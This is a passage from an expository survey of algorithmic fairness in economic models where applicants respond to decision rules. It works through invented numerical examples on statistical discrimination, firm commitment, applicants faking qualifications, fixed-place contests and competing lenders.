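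A common threshold h between 0.4 and 0.8 rejects some qualified members of group 1 and accepts some unqualified members of group 2. TPR − FPR is (1 − h)/0.6 in group 1 and h/0.8 in group 2, so the qualified share is 1 − h in group 1 and 0.75h in group 2. Both shares are 43% when h is about 0.57.

The next table also shows profit and welfare per applicant, assuming that the groups are the same size and each hire brings a gain or loss of 1. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for group 1.

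| Threshold | Stable? | Qualified | Accepted | Profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 for both | Yes | 60% / 30% | 60% / 65% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 0.57 for both | No | 43% / 43% | 31% / 59% | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 for both | Yes | 20% / 60% | 7% / 60% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 / 0.80 | Yes | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 0.60 | 0.78 |

At the balanced equilibrium, the firm is indifferent between all thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8, because raising the threshold within this range loses as much from rejecting qualified members of group 1 as it saves from rejecting unqualified members of group 2. If slightly more people qualify than expected, the firm does better with the lowest of these thresholds, and if slightly fewer qualify, it does better with the highest. A small measurement error is therefore enough to send the market to one of the lopsided outcomes.

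The firm earns most at the threshold of 0.80, where total welfare is lowest, so the ranking of equilibria within one group does not hold once a common rule links two groups. The possible outcomes also depend on the reward. Both lopsided equilibria are stable for rewards between about 0.55 and 0.69, but only the stricter one exists below that range and only the more lenient one above it.

The firm can solve the problem in this case by using a different rule for each group. Liu and colleagues prove that if a perfect rule exists for each group, separate rules give every group at least as high a qualification rate as any equilibrium under a common rule. A colour-blind requirement therefore does harm here, while equalized odds does not, because the separate rules satisfy it.

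The result does not hold when scores are imperfect. Liu and colleagues warn that separate rules can then trap a group in a low equilibrium if the firm's best rule for that group alone discourages its members more than a common rule would. This happens to group B in the earlier example with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. In Liu and colleagues' credit-score simulations, the harm from separate rules was large for some starting rates and absent for others.

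In a second case, applicants have several features, and the best way to combine them differs between groups. Liu and colleagues mention recommendation letters, which often emphasize different traits for women and men. Here a rule is a set of weights on the features, and the groups are mirror images, so neither has an inherent disadvantage. If the reward and costs are as before and the two groups' best weights point 45 degrees apart, 60% of a group qualify when the firm uses that group's own weights, and 30% when it uses the other group's.

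If the firm gains more from a qualified hire than it loses on an unqualified one, it chooses the weights that suit whichever group is more qualified. This keeps that group ahead, so both lopsided outcomes are stable and the balanced one is not. The firm also earns less in the balanced outcome, so it has no reason to maintain it.

If the firm loses more on an unqualified hire than it gains on a qualified one, there is no stable equilibrium. The firm chooses the weights that suit the less qualified group, because more of that group's members need screening out. The group then invests more and overtakes the other, so the firm switches weights, and the groups trade places every round. An audit in any round would find a gap of 30 percentage points, which would reverse direction in the next round.

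Subsidies can restore a lost equilibrium when one group has much higher costs. If group 1's costs range from 0 to 2.5 instead of from 0 to 1, the firm that cares more about qualified hires has only one equilibrium in which anyone qualifies. It favours group 2, with rates of 12% for group 1 and 60% for group 2. A subsidy that halves group 1's costs allows two stable outcomes, with rates of 24% and 60% or of 48% and 30%. Group 1 does better in both, but group 2 does worse in the second. Fang and Moro describe a more pessimistic model by Levin (2009), in which workers arrive one at a time and discrimination can persist long after a policy improves the disadvantaged group's access to resources.

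### A firm that fixes its rule first

In Coate and Loury's game, the firm chooses its threshold after applicants have invested, and takes their behaviour as given. A firm that can commit announces its threshold first, taking into account how applicants will respond. If applicants know and believe the announcement, a self-fulfilling stereotype cannot persist in the running example, because the firm earns far more from a group at a threshold of 0.4 than at 0.8 and would announce 0.4 for both groups.

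Commitment can therefore reverse the ranking of rules. In the example where a common threshold moved group B out of its worse equilibrium, a firm that commits to separate thresholds picks 0.6 for group B because it then earns 0.16 per member instead of 0.04. Welfare is then 0.98 under separate thresholds and 0.97 under the common one, whatever the firm initially believed.

But commitment doesn't always help applicants. When costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.7, there is no bad equilibrium to escape, and the firm uses commitment to raise the threshold from 0.35 to 0.45, which makes 71% of the group qualify instead of 65%. Profit rises from 0.42 to 0.48, but applicants' average gain falls from 0.57 to 0.48, so total welfare falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Once 71% have qualified, the firm could increase its profit to 0.50 by breaking its promise and lowering the threshold to 0.29. If applicants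 expect this, the promise has no effect, so something has to hold the firm to its rule, such as a law, its reputation or a published algorithm that it cannot easily change.

In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) use commitment to derive a fairness criterion from the sole goal of minimizing crime. A court sees a noisy signal of whether each person has committed a crime, and it commits to a conviction rule in advance. Groups may differ in their opportunities for legal work and in how much a conviction hurts them, but the signal is equally informative about everyone. Under these assumptions, the best rule gives every group the same true positive rate (TPR), the share of guilty people convicted, and the same false positive rate (FPR), the share of innocent people convicted.

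The proof takes four steps.

1. The court can set a separate rule for each group, so it minimizes total crime by minimizing crime in each group.
2. A group's crime rate can only fall as TPR − FPR rises, because this difference is how much more likely a person is to be convicted if they commit a crime. The court should therefore make the difference as large as possible.
3. Let f_c(s) and f_i(s) be the frequencies of signal s among guilty and innocent people. TPR − FPR adds up f_c(s) − f_i(s) over all the signals that lead to conviction. The sum is largest if the court convicts when f_c(s) is at least f_i(s) and acquits otherwise.
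4. Opportunities and costs do not appear in this rule, and the signal frequencies are the same in both groups. The rule is therefore the same too, and so are both error rates.

In the hiring game, a decision-maker who wants as many people as possible to qualify would likewise set the threshold at 0.5 for everyone, because the incentive to qualify is strongest there. With the earlier costs, which run up to 0.7 in group A and 0.9 in group B, 71% of group A and 56% of group B then qualify. In each group, this percentage is also the probability that an applicant who scores exactly 0.5 is qualified.

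This conflicts with a popular view of fairness, which Jung and colleagues associate with Corbett-Davies and others, that a decision-maker should demand the same probability from everyone. This rule is right for accuracy when behaviour is fixed. But it means using a group's average against its members, and since no individual can change that average, using it only distorts incentives when behaviour responds.

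The theorem depends on what the firm maximizes as well as on whether it commits. A firm that commits but maximizes profit would choose thresholds of 0.45 for group A and 0.48 for group B, and so would not equalize the error rates.

Jung and colleagues also work out how much survives when the signal is not the same in both groups:

- If the largest possible TPR − FPR is the same in both groups, the best rule still gives them equal incentives, but their error rates may differ.
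- If the largest possible value differs, the best rule generally equalizes neither incentives nor error rates. For normal distributions and many similar ones, equalizing one error rate still leads to less crime than equalizing incentives.
- If the police inspect one group more often, the best rule still equalizes both error rates among the people they inspect.

To illustrate the second result, suppose signals are normally distributed, and guilt shifts the signal by one standard deviation in the first group and by two in the second. The largest possible value of TPR − FPR is then 0.38 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. Equalizing incentives forces the second group's value down to 0.38, which wastes much of its better signal. With a common false positive rate of 22%, the values are 0.37 and 0.67, close to the largest possible in both groups.

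A court could also aim for equal crime rates, the counterpart of equal qualification rates in hiring. Jung and colleagues find that this leads to less crime than equal incentives only if the signal is sufficiently more informative about the group more inclined to crime. Otherwise, the court could equalize the rates only by weakening the other group's incentive to obey the law.

### Meeting several criteria at once

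Commitment also matters for the impossibility theorem from 2016. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) states a version in which no two of demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency can hold together, with the same exceptions as before. Sufficiency is stricter than predictive parity because it also requires equal qualification rates among the people the firm rejects.

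Most researchers treat the exception for equal qualification rates as a curiosity, since a decision-maker usually cannot control those rates. Somerstep and colleagues reply, much like Penn and Patty, that the rates can change. They argue that a policymaker who anticipates people's responses can equalize the rates in the long run, given enough flexibility in how to remedy past inequities. In their main example, workers start at different skill levels and choose how far to raise them.

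In the simple hiring game, an acceptance rule alone cannot meet all the criteria when the cost of qualifying differs between groups. Suppose again that costs run up to 0.7 in group A and 0.9 in group B. The firm can get 56% of each group to qualify by setting a threshold of 0.5 for group B and 0.26 for group A, which weakens group A's incentive to qualify. But it then accepts 54% of unqualified applicants in group A and 25% in group B. To meet all the criteria, the policymaker also has to change the cost of qualifying or, as Penn and Patty propose, the value of acceptance.

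### When the market sets the reward

Every example in this section so far treats the reward for acceptance as fixed. In *Statistical Discrimination, Affirmative Action, and Mismatch*, Ryoo (1995) objects that employers and workers in Coate and Loury's game could easily agree on a better arrangement, such as a bond that the worker posts and the firm keeps if the worker turns out to be unqualified.

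In the running example, let the bond be slightly more than the reward of 1. Unqualified applicants then don't apply, because they would lose more than they gain. The firm can accept everyone who applies, whatever it believes about their group, since the bond would cover any loss. A qualified applicant is sure of the full reward, which exceeds even the highest cost of qualifying, 0.60. Everyone therefore qualifies and the discriminatory equilibrium disappears, so a regulator would not need any fairness criterion. Welfare is 1.54 per applicant, about twice as much as in the better equilibrium without a bond.

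Bonds of this size are unrealistic for most jobs. The firm would have to prove that a worker is unqualified, and workers would have to trust it not to invent a reason for keeping the money. People from poorer groups may also be unable to raise the money. But a probation period with low pay works in a similar way, so the objection has some force where employers soon find out how good a worker is.

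Ryoo takes the objection to suggest that the contract in Coate and Loury's game might not last in a real market. He therefore builds a model in which no better contract exists because workers are unsure of their own ability. In this model, equal representation in the harder job puts some workers in jobs that suit them badly. If the groups' costs differ substantially, the loss from this mismatch can outweigh the long-term gain from better incentives.

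Fang and Moro note that competition between employers can set wages without changing Coate and Loury's main conclusions, as long as each worker's output does not depend on how many others do each job. Moro and Norman (2004) study the case where output does depend on this. In their model, firms need both complex and simple work, and each kind is worth more when there is plenty of the other.

Suppose again that output is √(C × S), where C is complex labour and S is simple labour. When there is half as much complex as simple labour, a qualified worker adds 0.71 in a complex job and 0.35 in a simple one. If more members of group A qualify and the two amounts become equal, a qualified worker adds 0.50 in either job. Complex work then carries no premium, so members of group B have no reason to become qualified. Firms also become more selective about which members of group B they put in complex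 jobs.

In this model, one group's investment discourages the other's. Identical groups may therefore specialize in different jobs even if there is only one equilibrium in which they behave alike. Group B can't escape discrimination by coordinating on group A's behaviour, because that would change wages. Ending discrimination can also make group A worse off, so the ranking of outcomes with and without discrimination depends on how the analyst weights the groups.

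The effect of group size also differs. Keeping a whole group in simple jobs becomes harder as the group gets larger, because complex work becomes scarcer and more valuable until firms recruit from that group. But the smaller group also gains more from keeping the larger one out of complex jobs. Fang and Moro suggest that this may explain why segregation of a majority, as in South Africa under apartheid, needed the force of law.

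In this setting, demographic parity has no predictable effect. It may remove all the unequal equilibria or only some, and it may leave the group it is meant to help worse off. Fang and Moro report that a quota combined with equal average pay across groups in each job would equalize outcomes in the simplified model, but they doubt that a government could easily apply this in a more complex economy.

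### What a comparison must state

Readers can judge a welfare ranking of fairness criteria only if the analyst states:

1. which equilibria each criterion allows, and whether the ranking compares the best, the worst or the one reached from a given starting belief;
2. how quickly the firm revises its beliefs, and how the analyst measures welfare if the market never settles;
3. whether the firm fixes its rule before applicants invest, and what keeps it from changing the rule later;
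4. what the decision-maker is trying to maximize;
5. how informative the score is about each group, and whether the firm may use a different rule for each;
6. how large the groups are and how their costs differ;
7. who sets the reward, and whether one group's investment changes what the other can earn;
8. how much each group and the firm gain or lose, and the weights used to add these up.

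## When applicants can fake qualifications

In the hiring game so far, applicants could raise their scores only by becoming qualified. Some real applicants instead pay someone to take an exam for them, list skills they lack, or rent a place on a stranger's credit card account to improve their own credit record. Gaming means spending money or effort to raise a score without becoming qualified.

The resources applicants use for gaming lower the welfare sum and produce nothing in return. Gaming also changes whom the firm accepts. This usually hurts the firm, but Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) point out in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* that the firm benefits when a qualified applicant with a low score is accepted by gaming. The firm can raise its threshold so that faked scores are less likely to reach it, but some qualified applicants who would have passed honestly must then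 game as well or be rejected.

### The burden on qualified applicants

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the social burden as the average cost a qualified applicant must incur to be accepted. In its model, a firm that raises its threshold to counter gaming makes more accurate decisions but also increases the social burden. The increase can be larger for a group whose members start with lower scores or face higher costs to raise them.

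In this invented example, true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone with a true score of at least 0.5 is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and the cost of gaming is proportional to the increase in the score. Members of group A can raise their scores by up to 0.3 before the cost exceeds the reward, and members of group B by up to 0.1. The groups are equally large, and the firm uses one threshold for everyone. It gains 3 from each qualified hire and loses 2 on each unqualified one.

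The firm would set the threshold at 0.5 without gaming, but its best threshold with gaming is 0.6. It then accepts every qualified applicant in both groups, plus the members of group A with true scores between 0.3 and 0.5. Qualified applicants with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 have to game to be accepted, and the social burden is 0.03 in group A and 0.10 in group B.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) show in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that a subsidy to offset group B's higher costs can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the firm. Suppose the firm pays two thirds of group B's gaming costs, so that group B's members can also raise their scores by up to 0.3. A threshold of 0.8 now perfectly separates qualified from unqualified applicants in both groups.

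| | Threshold | Accepted, A / B | Applicants' average gain, A / B | Social burden, A / B | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 0.6 | 70% / 50% | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Subsidy for B | 0.8 | 50% / 50% | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 1.35 |

The subsidy closes the gaps in selection rates and social burden, but it makes applicants in both groups worse off. Group B gets no additional places, and its members pay three times as much for the ones they have. The firm earns more even after paying for the subsidy.

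### When a criterion encourages gaming

*Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) imposes a fairness criterion on the firm, unlike the studies by Milli and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. In its model, an unqualified applicant can game the selection by paying to draw a score from the same distribution as qualified applicants, as when someone hires a capable stand-in for an exam. Qualified applicants have no reason to do this. For an unqualified applicant, the expected gain from gaming equals the incentive to qualify, ω × (TPR − FPR), with the FPR measured among unqualified applicants who do not game.

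The threshold that gives people the most reason to study therefore also gives them the most reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues keep qualifications fixed, but if applicants could choose between studying and cheating, each would choose whichever was easier. A rule that gives a strong incentive would then lead to a lot of studying only if cheating were hard.

A firm that anticipates gaming moves its threshold away from the point where this incentive peaks. The firm breaks even on a hire when the applicant has a certain chance of being qualified. It lowers the threshold for a group whose qualification rate is above that chance and raises it for a group whose rate is below.

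In the running example, 60% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, and the thresholds are 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. If these qualification rates stay fixed and the cost of gaming is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a firm that commits to its rule in advance does best with thresholds of 0.25 for A and 0.95 for B. The true positive rate then rises from 84% to 94% in group A but falls from 36% to 11% in group B, so the defence against gaming harms honest applicants from the group with fewer qualified members.

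Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with US credit scores. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black borrowers was 14 percentage points when the lender ignored gaming, 36 when it took gaming into account, and 56 when gaming was also easier for Black borrowers. But the gap can shrink or reverse if both groups' qualification rates are below the break-even chance and members of the advantaged group can game easily.

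The effect of a fairness criterion depends on whether each group's threshold starts and ends above or below the peak. In one case, the score is equally informative about both groups, but group A's threshold starts below the peak and group B's starts above it.

- **Equalized odds** gives both groups the same incentive to game, as well as to qualify.
- **Equal opportunity** leads to a common threshold here, somewhere between the two original ones. If the common threshold is below the peak, group A's threshold has moved closer to the peak, and if it is above, group B's has. At least one group therefore games more, unless the common threshold coincides with an original one.
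- **Demographic parity** allows different thresholds. It can move group A's threshold from below the peak to far above it, and group B's in the opposite direction, so that both groups game less.

Zhang and colleagues prove that equal opportunity and demographic parity differ in this way in such cases. This does not make parity the safer choice in general, because in many situations either criterion encourages gaming in one group and discourages it in the other. Both groups may also game more, as happened for some gaming costs in the simulation with Black and Hispanic borrowers.

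Zhang and colleagues also find that a fairness criterion can help a firm that ignores gaming, by moving its thresholds closer to those it would choose if it took gaming into account. In one simulation with white and Asian borrowers, equal opportunity raised the lender's profit from Asian borrowers from 0.181 to 0.201 and from white borrowers from 0.396 to 0.397. Without gaming, the criterion could not raise both profits, because the lender's own thresholds would already maximize total profit.

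### When a fair rule becomes the less fair one

On the original data, a classifier may also have a smaller gap between groups than an ordinary one, but a larger gap after applicants respond. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) call this a fairness reversal in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*. They assume the classifier cannot use group membership when it makes a decision and everyone can raise their score by the same limited amount.

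In the running example, with qualification rates fixed at 60% and 20%, applying a common threshold t to the score produces a gap in selection rates of 0.8t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 0.5. An ordinary classifier uses a threshold of 0.6, which gives a gap of 19.2 percentage points. A classifier trained to narrow the gap might use 0.7, which reduces it to 16.8 points.

If applicants can raise their scores by up to 0.3, the two thresholds are effectively 0.3 and 0.4. The gap is then 16.8 points under the ordinary classifier and 19.2 under the fair one, the reverse of before. The firm could restore the original decisions by adding 0.3 to each threshold, but many qualified applicants would then have to inflate their scores to get places they would otherwise have got without doing so.

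For classifiers that use one score, Estornell and colleagues prove that a reversal happens over some range of gaming abilities if and only if the fair threshold is higher than the ordinary one. This holds for gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, if the gap has a single peak as the threshold changes. A sufficient condition is that the gap peaks below the ordinary threshold and the classifier puts a modest weight on fairness. In such data, the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the ordinary threshold. The fair classifier narrows the gap by rejecting people in this range, but of those it rejects, they need the smallest score increase to get back in.

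In the one-score model, a fair classifier avoids this problem if it narrows the gap by accepting more of the disadvantaged group. The stricter classifier, however, is harder to game and may end up more accurate than the ordinary one.

To see how often the condition holds, Estornell and colleagues used data on law students, criminal defendants and communities. For single features, their plots for law students and defendants show a higher fair threshold in every case except the count of juvenile offences, where the gap was negligible at any threshold. For classifiers that use many features, they describe reversals as common, and three of their four representative cases show a reversal. These results show that the risk is widespread, but a reversal still depends on how far applicants can raise their scores.

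### Improving or gaming

Fairness reversal concerns gaming alone, but comparing welfare also requires predicting how many applicants would improve instead. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, the firm announces a threshold, and each applicant, who already has a score, decides whether to improve, game or do nothing. Improving and gaming both add a random amount to the score. Improving costs more but tends to add more, and it makes an unqualified applicant qualified.

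In their credit-score simulation, scores run from 0 to 1, and acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant. Gaming reduces the applicant's payoff by 0.2 and raises the score by 0.07 to 0.45. Improving reduces the payoff by 0.3 and raises an unqualified applicant's score by 0.45 to 0.85.

1. An unqualified applicant who is less than 0.45 below the threshold is certain to pass by improving.
2. Gaming saves 0.1, so such an applicant prefers it only if it has less than a 10% chance of failing. With the distribution in the simulation, this is true within about 0.12 of the threshold.
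3. Applicants further away improve, as long as their chance of passing is at least 30%. This is true up to about 0.71 below the threshold.
4. Those even further away do nothing.

The applicants who fake qualifications are therefore those who just miss the threshold. If improving is harder, some applicants far from the threshold also fake qualifications, and only those between the two groups improve. If improving is harder still, nobody improves.

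Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under some conditions on the scores and costs, a firm that anticipates these responses sets a higher threshold than one that ignores them. More unqualified applicants then improve and fewer get in by gaming, but more qualified applicants have to game. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the firm instead lowers its threshold for a mostly qualified group. Applicants in that model cannot improve, so the firm cannot turn gamers into qualified applicants by being stricter.

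Fairness constraints change this mix in a way that resembles the patronizing equilibrium. Equal opportunity and demographic parity typically lower the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raise it for the advantaged one. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that fewer members of the disadvantaged group then improve and more of its unqualified members fake qualifications, while the opposite happens in the advantaged group. This result depends on a higher threshold encouraging improvement, which it does only up to a certain level.

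The effect appeared in the simulation when the lender ignored applicants' responses. About 34% of Black borrowers and 76% of white borrowers were qualified at the start. Both criteria led to a lower final qualification rate among Black borrowers than the unconstrained rule did. The lender's decisions also stopped meeting the criterion once borrowers responded, because the lender had checked it on their original scores.

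A lender that anticipated how applicants would respond did better than one that didn't. Under demographic parity, it lowered the threshold for Black borrowers only modestly, since some of them would improve and help close the gap. The difference between the two lenders was larger under parity than under equal opportunity, so an evaluation of parity depends heavily on whether the firm understands how applicants will respond.

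Both groups have the same costs and chances of success in this model, which favours the view that a strict threshold will encourage the disadvantaged group to improve. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also measure the firm's profit and the qualification rates, not total welfare. The choice of measure matters for applicants who are already qualified, because improving raises only their scores. The money they spend on it counts as a loss in total welfare, just as money spent on gaming does.

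### Requiring equal effort

*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) lets an outside party, such as a regulator, target improvement directly by deciding which features are worth improving. The firm must then keep the gap between the groups' efforts on those features within a tolerance. It can maximize either accuracy or what the paper calls social welfare, the total true quality of applicants after they have made an effort. This measure does not subtract the cost of the effort.

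Leaving out the cost of effort can exaggerate the loss from a tighter tolerance. Suppose the firm pays 1 for each unit of effort, and each unit adds 1 to an applicant's true quality. The cost of effort is half its square in group A and its square in group B. Each member of group A then makes an effort of 1, and each member of group B makes an effort of 0.5. If the firm has to halve this gap in effort and can only change the common payment, it must halve the payment. Both groups then make half as much effort, and the total gain in quality for one member of each group falls from 1.5 to 0.75. But the gain minus the cost of effort falls only from 0.75 to 0.56, a loss of a quarter instead of a half.

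When the firm uses more than one feature, it can shift the reward towards features that both groups improve about equally. Efthymiou and colleagues examined this using eight features from the Adult dataset of US census records. They treated education, occupation and type of employer as desirable to improve, and divided people into groups by age, country or education.

When the firm maximized accuracy, the division by education had the lowest accuracy at strict tolerances and recovered most slowly as the tolerance loosened, because its groups differed in the features that the regulator wanted people to improve. When the firm maximized welfare and both groups had the same costs, the loss disappeared quickly for all three divisions. Doubling one group's costs led to some welfare loss in every division at strict tolerances. The plots measure accuracy as a squared distance from the best rule and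 welfare in the model's own units, so they don't show the loss in dollars or in qualified people.

Efthymiou and colleagues derive the exact welfare loss for one class of constraints, in which the gain from applicants' effort is proportional to the square root of the tolerance. A regulator who cuts the tolerance to a quarter of its value therefore halves the gain, and a small loosening has the largest effect when the tolerance is very strict.

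### A ranking that gaming reverses

This invented example compares equal opportunity with demographic parity for two groups of equal size. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted, and the firm gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 1 on an unqualified one, so an unqualified hire adds nothing to total welfare. Half of group A and a quarter of group B can qualify at a cost of 0.5. For everyone else, qualifying costs more than it is worth.

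A test has three possible results. A qualified applicant gets a high result with probability 0.8 and a middle one otherwise. An unqualified applicant gets a middle result with probability 0.2 and a low one otherwise.

Under equal opportunity, the firm accepts only applicants with high results, since more unqualified than qualified applicants get middle ones. It accepts 40% of group A and 20% of group B. Under demographic parity, the firm must equalize these rates, and it loses least by also accepting members of group B with middle results, which raises the group's selection rate to 40%. The incentive to qualify is 0.8 under both standards, so the same people qualify. Parity gives higher welfare because the firm no longer rejects qualified members of group B who get a middle result.

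Suppose any unqualified applicant can pay 0.3 to guarantee a middle result. Under equal opportunity, nobody does this, because a middle result is worthless. Under parity, if the firm kept accepting all middle results, everyone in group B would fake one, including those who could qualify. Far more than 40% of the group would then get in, so the firm has to accept only some of these results.

Faking raises an applicant's chance of a middle result by 80 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the firm accepts at least three eighths of applicants with middle results. If the firm accepted fewer, nobody would fake and its selection rate for group B would stay below 28%. In equilibrium, the firm therefore accepts exactly three eighths of them, and five ninths of group B's unqualified members fake.

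| | Qualified and accepted, A / B | Gaming cost per member of B | Welfare, A / B | Welfare per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, with or without gaming | 40% / 20% | 0 | 0.55 / 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Demographic parity, no gaming | 40% / 25% | 0 | 0.55 / 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Demographic parity, with gaming | 40% / 22% | 0.125 | 0.55 / 0.19 | 0.37 |

Parity drops from first place to last when applicants can fake qualifications. Group B now spends as much on faking as on qualifying. Its members are still better off under parity than under equal opportunity, with an average gain of 0.15 instead of 0.075, but the firm loses about twice as much as they gain. Someone who weights group B's gains at least 2.2 times as heavily as profit would still choose parity.

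The reversal happens whenever faking costs between about 0.03 and 0.53. Above that range, too few people fake to reverse parity's advantage. Below it, faking wastes very little.

### When applicants only partly know the rule

The applicants in this case know which standard the firm applies to them. If the firm kept its rule secret, fewer of them would realize that a middle result was worth faking, but secrecy can mislead qualified applicants. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, argue that publishing a fairness constraint can lead to a fairness reversal, while hiding it reduces the number of qualified people accepted. In their model, hiding the constraint also makes both groups spend more on changing their features, because they aim at the wrong standard.

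Lv and colleagues propose a compromise in which the firm publishes a list of fairness criteria it might be using but does not reveal which one applies. Applicants apply repeatedly and revise their beliefs after each decision, using a version of Bayes' rule with an added parameter that makes them react more or less strongly. Suppose the list has four criteria and an applicant considers each equally likely. If she had a 60% chance of acceptance under demographic parity and a 30% chance under each of the others, the ordinary rule would raise her belief that the firm uses demographic parity from 25% to 40% after an acceptance.

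As applicants learned more about the rule, both the gap in selection rates and the welfare measure rose. When they learned slowly, the gap rose from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after forty, and welfare rose from 0.545 to 0.573. When they learned quickly, the gap rose from 0.182 to 0.196 and welfare from 0.561 to 0.597. In the main experiments, which used three real datasets and a synthetic one, the gap stayed below its level under full disclosure.

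This advantage may not last. Lv and colleagues prove that applicants' beliefs converge on the true criterion, and by then applicants know as much as if the firm had published it. The advantage could persist if new applicants kept replacing experienced ones, which is plausible because few people apply to the same employer or bank forty times, but the newcomers would also know the least about how to get accepted.

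Lv and colleagues define social welfare as the number of truly qualified people the firm accepts, although one of their theorems also subtracts the cost of gaming. In the case with three test results, the firm accepts slightly more qualified applicants under parity than under equal opportunity, even when people can fake qualifications (31% of all applicants compared with 30%). Parity therefore still ranks first by the number of qualified people accepted, but it ranks last when the cost of gaming is subtracted.

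## Limited places, competing firms and the firm's own investment

The hiring game has a single firm that can accept any number of applicants and cannot improve the score it uses. But a university has a fixed number of places, someone rejected by one bank can apply to another, and an employer can pay for a more accurate test. Each of these differences can change which criterion produces the highest welfare.

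### A fixed number of places

When the number of places is fixed, an applicant who gets in takes a place from someone else. Applicants ignore that person's loss, so they may have too much reason to qualify, whereas in the hiring game they have too little.

Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, model such a competition as a contest.

1. Each candidate chooses an effort m, at a cost of Cm²/2. C can differ between groups, for example because poor families find it harder to pay for preparatory courses.
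2. The candidate's quality is m plus a random amount.
3. The decision-maker knows m, sees a noisy estimate of quality, and combines the two into an expected quality. The noise can also differ between groups.
4. The share α of candidates with the highest expected quality each receive a reward S, and the others receive nothing.

This contest has exactly one equilibrium. Self-fulfilling stereotypes cannot arise in it, because groups with the same costs and noise always have the same selection rate. The main purpose of parity in Coate and Loury's game was to remove such stereotypes, so that reason for imposing it does not apply here.

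The equilibrium is simplest when the reward is so large that luck hardly matters. Nobody makes an effort that costs more than the reward, so the highest worthwhile effort is √(2S/C). Candidates raise their effort to meet the selection standard up to this level, and give up if the standard is higher. If the group with lower costs is large enough to fill every place, it takes almost all of them. Otherwise all its members get in, and the other group competes for the remaining places.

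In an invented example, the reward is 200, and C is 1 in group A and 4 in group B. The highest worthwhile effort is then 20 in group A and 10 in group B. In the table, "few places" means that the groups are equally large and 20% of candidates get in. "Many places" means that group A makes up a fifth of candidates and 60% get in. Net gain is the reward minus the cost of effort, averaged over the whole group.

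| | Selected, A / B | Average effort, A / B | Average quality of those selected | Net gain, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few places, no requirement | 40% / 0% | 8 / 0 | 20 | 0 / 0 |
| Few places, demographic parity | 20% / 20% | 4 / 2 | 15 | 0 / 0 |
| Many places, no requirement | 100% / 50% | 10 / 5 | 10 | 150 / 0 |
| Many places, demographic parity | 60% / 60% | 12 / 6 | 12 | 0 / 0 |

Under demographic parity, candidates compete only within their own group. Group B's average effort rises in both cases because its members still have to outdo one another to get in. In a patronizing equilibrium, their average effort falls instead.

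Parity lowers group A's effort when places are few, because it halves the group's places. When places are many, parity raises group A's effort, because its members have to outdo each other. Without parity, they only have to match the standard at which group B gives up, which takes 50 in effort for a reward of 200.

Emelianov and colleagues prove that, when costs differ between groups and rewards are large, parity raises the quality of those selected if there are more places than members of the lower-cost group, and lowers it otherwise. With a fixed set of candidates, parity could never raise quality, because an unconstrained decision-maker already picks the best.

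Ranking the rules by welfare gives a different order from ranking them by quality. With few places, group B's selection rate rises from zero to 20%, but its members make no net gain, because the effort of those who compete uses up the whole value of a place. With many places, parity eliminates group A's entire surplus of 150 per member and gives group B no net gain. Candidates lose 30 each on average, while the firm gets 1.2 more units of quality per candidate, so total welfare rises only if a unit of quality is worth more than 25 to the firm. A regulator who looked only at selection rates and quality would miss the candidates' losses, because both measures improve.

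The net gains are exactly zero only in the limit of large rewards. When rewards are small, the cost of effort falls roughly with the square of the reward, so candidates keep a larger share of what they win and an extra place benefits group B. In Emelianov and colleagues' simulations, selection rates and quality were already close to the limit at a reward of 100.

If the groups differ only in noise, the noisier group has the higher selection rate when the reward is large. The decision-maker relies more on effort when it cannot measure quality well, which makes effort a more reliable way to be selected. Parity then equalizes selection rates with almost no loss of quality. With small rewards and few places, the noisier group has the lower selection rate, as it does when candidates don't respond. The effect of noise also reverses if the decision-maker cannot see effort.

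Candidates may exert more effort than the equilibrium predicts. Emelianov and colleagues simulated candidates who respond each year to the previous year's standard. Efforts rose until one group dropped out, then the other did too, and the cycle repeated. Average effort over the cycle was well above its equilibrium level in both groups. When candidates responded to the whole history instead, average effort approached the equilibrium.

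Where effort is mostly waste, a policy that reduces it can be better than parity. Emelianov and colleagues mention a two-person contest, analysed by Schotter and Weigelt in 1992, in which adding a bonus to the disadvantaged person's score reduces both people's effort and raises the disadvantaged person's chance of winning. Lower effort may be a benefit when people compete for a fixed number of places, although critics of affirmative action usually count it against the policy.

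### When every lender is fair but the market is not

When there are several firms, an applicant often needs only one of them to say yes. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows that a market can violate equal opportunity even if every lender's classifier satisfies it. The size of the violation depends on how strongly the classifiers' decisions are correlated and how much their data overlap.

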